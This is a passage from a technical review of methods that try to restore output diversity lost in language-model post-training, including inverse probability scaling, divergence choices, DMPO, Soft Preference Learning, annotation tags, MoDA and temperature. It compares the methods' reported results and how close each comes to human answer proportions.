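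The paper derives that this training leads to each answer having a probability proportional to its reward. If p is an answer's probability, r its reward and S the sum of the rewards of all possible answers, training changes the answer's score at a rate of r − pS, which is zero when p = r/S.

The main test was HypoSpace, a set of problems for which researchers can list every valid answer, such as all the causal diagrams that fit some data. The table shows the share of valid answers that a trained model found:

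| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Rules for gene interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but they depend on the group size. A group of 4 found 17.6% of the causal diagrams, hardly more than GRPO, because it gives only a crude estimate of each answer's frequency. With the setting that gave the best result, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 found 42.0%, 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%. The paper attributes the instability to very large rewards for rare answers, and limits these rewards by setting a minimum for the estimated frequency.

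The method would have little effect on free text. If all 16 answers in a group are different texts, each has a frequency of 1/16 and every reward grows 16-fold. GRPO rescales rewards within the group, so the update is the same as without the method. To make the method useful for free text, someone would first have to decide which texts count as the same answer.

Sampling answers in proportion to their reward can also preserve poor ones. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have rewards of 0.1 each, the good one gets only 9% of the probability.

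The paper's drug-design test shows how much such gains depend on the baseline. On one task, with up to 5,000 evaluations, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on a task of the same name, REINVENT found its first hundred high-scoring molecules in only about 1,400 evaluations.

### Choosing a divergence between forward and reverse KL

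A developer can also keep the proportions of the reference policy, remove its wrong answers, and change how training approaches this filtered target. The family of divergences that connects the two KLs is

D_c = [1 − Σ G(y)^c π(y)^(1−c)] / [c(1 − c)], summed over the answers,

where G is the target, π the policy and c a number between 0 and 1. As c approaches 1, D_c becomes forward KL from the target, and as c approaches 0 it becomes reverse KL.

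The choice of c matters when a model can't be both accurate and complete. For example, one policy might give every correct answer in the right proportions but be correct only half the time, while another is always correct but never gives the answers that make up half of the target.

| c | Complete, but right half the time | Always right, but half the answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward KL) | 0.69 | infinite |
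| 0.9 | 0.74 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.74 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | infinite | 0.69 |

The parameter therefore sets how heavily training penalizes omissions relative to errors. This is consistent with the more diverse answers that training closer to forward KL has produced. Among the methods that change reward training, this one comes closest to keeping the proportions found in human behavior, provided that the reference policy still has them.

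Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, try to incorporate forward KL into ordinary reinforcement learning with a method called distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO). DMPO samples a group of answers to each problem and computes two distributions over them. An answer's probability is proportional to exp(reward/α) in the first, where α is a temperature, and to exp(average log probability per token) in the second. DMPO then adds the mean squared difference between the two distributions to the GRPO loss.

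The main test compared DMPO with GRPO on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where it is easy to find a valid answer but hard to find a good one. The quality ratio compares each answer with a specialized solver's and counts invalid answers as zero. DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4% on problems presented as pictures, and 43.9% and 40.1% on problems in text. On six mathematics tests, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%.

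DMPO slightly improves quality, but the paper gives little evidence that it keeps variety. The main experiments measure the quality of answers but not their variety, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, a result Li and colleagues call "structured diversity". GRPO's answers shrank to under 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed at about 400, so DMPO may have scored better because it kept reasoning at length.

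The method also covers modes less strongly than forward KL would:

- It can only protect answers that appear in the group, and an answer that the policy never samples gets no help.
- Squared error puts a small limit on the cost of an omission. If a group has eight equally good answers and the policy's distribution drops one completely, the loss is only 0.002.
- Averaging log probabilities per token hides differences in length. At an average of −0.1 per token, a 200-token answer looks as likely as a 100-token answer, although its actual probability is about 22,000 times lower. The paper's claim that the policy would sample answers in proportion to exp(reward/α) therefore doesn't follow.

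### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues call their method with separate weights for entropy and for closeness to the reference policy Soft Preference Learning. It maximizes

(average reward) + α H(π) + β × (average of ln ref over the policy's answers)

With α = β, this is the ordinary objective. The optimal policy is proportional to ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(R(y)/α). For two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy's odds are now the odds of the raters' vote raised to the power 1/α. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer 98% of the probability at α = 0.1, 69% at α = 0.5 and exactly 60% at α = 1.

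At the optimum, the ratio α/β acts as a temperature applied to whole texts, so raising α raises the temperature. Unlike a temperature applied to each token, it preserves the ranking of the texts by likelihood.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the preference dataset HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11, and compared it with ordinary preference training (DPO) sampled at higher token temperatures. In all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures, their method gave more diversity at the same quality than raising the temperature did. In six pairings, it also beat high temperature combined with methods that cut off unlikely tokens. In the other three, those sampling methods did as well or better without any new training.

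More diversity also helped on hard mathematics problems. With 128 attempts per problem, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more of the hard school-level problems than DPO, and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. The hard problems are only part of a sample of 200, so these margins are uncertain. DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

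The vote shares are reproduced exactly only at α = 1, but performance was best at ratios between ordinary training and that point, and quality fell at higher ratios. Slocum and colleagues suggest that one reason is that an α of 1 also preserves the raters' random errors. Another possible reason follows from the formula. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, the reference probabilities are raised to the power 0.1, so a text that is 1,000 times less likely than another under the reference policy becomes about half as likely. Incoherent texts are then much more likely to appear.

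### Letting a label choose the behavior

Karouzos and colleagues linked part of the lost variety in Olmo 3 to narrow fine-tuning data. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, address this by separating what an answer is about from how it is written. Their method has three stages:

1. Before pretraining, a language model adds short tags to each chunk of text, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the text.
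2. In fine-tuning, each chosen answer also has tags, but training ignores errors in predicting them. The model learns how to answer, given the tags, without learning which tags are common in the fine-tuning data.
3. When a user asks a question, the model first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and asked for stories that begin with "Once upon a time". A larger model labeled each story's location, genre and six other attributes, and the researchers calculated the average entropy of the labels:

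| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

The annotations recovered 85% of the lost entropy in the largest model, 56% in the middle one and 73% in the smallest. The paper's headline claim of six times less collapse therefore holds only for the largest.

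The largest annotated model performed about as well as its ordinary counterpart. It averaged 62.3% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary model, and scored 36.4% on school mathematics, compared with 35.4%.

Both the pretraining tags and the tags written before each answer were necessary. Without the tags before each answer, the largest model's entropy fell to 7.01. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on stories covering only 5, 14 or 48 topics. Narrower data made the ordinary model's stories narrower, but the annotated model was much less affected.

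The main drawback is that a developer can't add the method to a finished model. The experiments also stop at supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the variety would remain after reward training. And the same language model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the tags, labeled the stories and rated their quality, which may favor models trained on its tags.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains existing models to behave differently depending on a role number in their instructions. Its method, MoDA, adds "You are role 1" through "You are role 6" to the instructions and samples one answer per role. Each answer receives a diversity reward based on how far its meaning is from the *nearest* of the other five, so one unusual answer can't earn the reward for all six. An answer receives this reward only if its quality score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model to the same prompt.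 Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which the model could otherwise use to appear diverse.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. The model answers normally when its instructions don't give it a role. Without a role, its average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without written reasoning and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. Part of such gains may come from better formatting, since a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 16% before training on one of the tests, MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

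Quality held up less reliably when the roles were in use. On NoveltyBench, which tests for answers that are both distinct and useful, the quality score rose for two of the four models and fell for the other two, from 4.90 to 3.39 and from 4.14 to 2.70. Diversity rose most on open-ended chat questions, where the average distance between answers went from 0.14 to 0.91 for Qwen3-8B with written reasoning. At that distance, two answers to the same question were probably almost as different as unrelated texts. The quality figure listed beside this result is the average on the seven general tests, so it does not measure the quality of the chat answers.

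An ablation in *Forty Shades of Blue* supports the need for the threshold. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most diverse answers, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

### Asking for several answers, or raising the temperature

Users who can't retrain a model can ask it for several answers at once. In verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the model lists possible answers with a probability for each, and the user or a program draws one from the list. This could work when a model gives a narrow range of answers by default but can still produce others, as with the models studied by Dierking and colleagues that still gave the other side when asked.

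Springer and colleagues ran a closely related test without the probabilities. They asked publicly released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants, with up to 72 billion parameters, for several different stories in one reply. These stories were more varied than stories requested one at a time, but still clearly less varied than the base models'. Stories the assistants wrote after brainstorming were also less varied than the base models'.

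The stated probabilities may also be wrong, because a model has to know the human frequencies to state them, and experiments with simulated survey respondents suggest that models often misjudge how much people differ. A correct list would still include the poor behaviors. A model that described the drivers accurately would list squeezing past at 5%, so someone who sampled from the list would sometimes get reckless driving unless they removed it first.

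Raising the temperature is simpler, but it recovers less of the lost variety. Reward training at β = 0.1 can turn a 60–40 preference into 98–2. A temperature of 2 only brings it back to 88–12, and restoring 60–40 would take a temperature of 10.

Text falls apart long before that because temperature acts on every token. Suppose that at some point in a text the sensible tokens together have 99.9% of the probability, nearly all of it on one token, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The chance of picking an unsuitable token then grows as follows:

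| Temperature | Chance per token | Chance of at least one in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 27% | almost 100% |

Experiments show that raising the sampling temperature can make a model's stories more varied but also worse. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. Springer and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered the judged quality of their fine-tuned models' stories, and that beyond a certain point, raising the temperature further added no more variety.

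A small increase in temperature can still be worthwhile. In the mathematics experiment of Slocum and colleagues, sampling at a moderately higher temperature solved more of the hard problems over 128 attempts than sampling at the normal setting. Only one attempt per problem had to succeed, so spoiled attempts did little harm.

### Spread or human proportions

The targets of the reward-based methods can be compared at the obstacle. Suppose again that the reference policy copies the drivers, safe actions earn 1 and squeezing past earns 0, with β = 0.1 throughout:

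| Target | Left | Right | Wait | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Ordinary reward training | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | almost 0% |
| MARA | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | almost 0% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no penalty | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 43.0% | 33.3% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 32.0% | 30.4% | 28.3% | 9.3% |

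Ordinary reward training matches the careful drivers most closely, because it rewards their behaviors equally and its reference policy is accurate. MARA and inverse probability scaling also remove the reckless drivers, but they make waiting twice as common as it is among people. These methods boost the rarest good answer most, which helps someone searching for an unusual solution. For someone simulating traffic or a survey, they correct one error but introduce another. At α = 1, Soft Preference Learning makes reckless driving more common than it is among people, because a reward difference of 1 is then too small to suppress it.

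If the reference policy has already lost the waiting behavior, ordinary reward training has no waiting to preserve, and MARA can bring it back only if the policy still sometimes samples it. Neither method can learn from the reference policy how often people wait.

MoDA rewards each role for being unlike the others, so it has no target based on how often people give each answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives an example in which the model had to name a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night", including *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. People would also name more than one book, but they would be unlikely to name these books in these proportions.

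Springer and colleagues' annotation method is meant to preserve the frequencies that a model learned in pretraining. The fine-tuned model generates its own tags, but fine-tuning did not penalize errors in predicting them, so the model should produce each tag about as often as it did after pretraining. However, the tests measured only the spread of the stories' attributes, using entropy, which is a poor check on proportions. A model that sets 70% of its stories in villages and 30% in cities has the same entropy as one that does the reverse.
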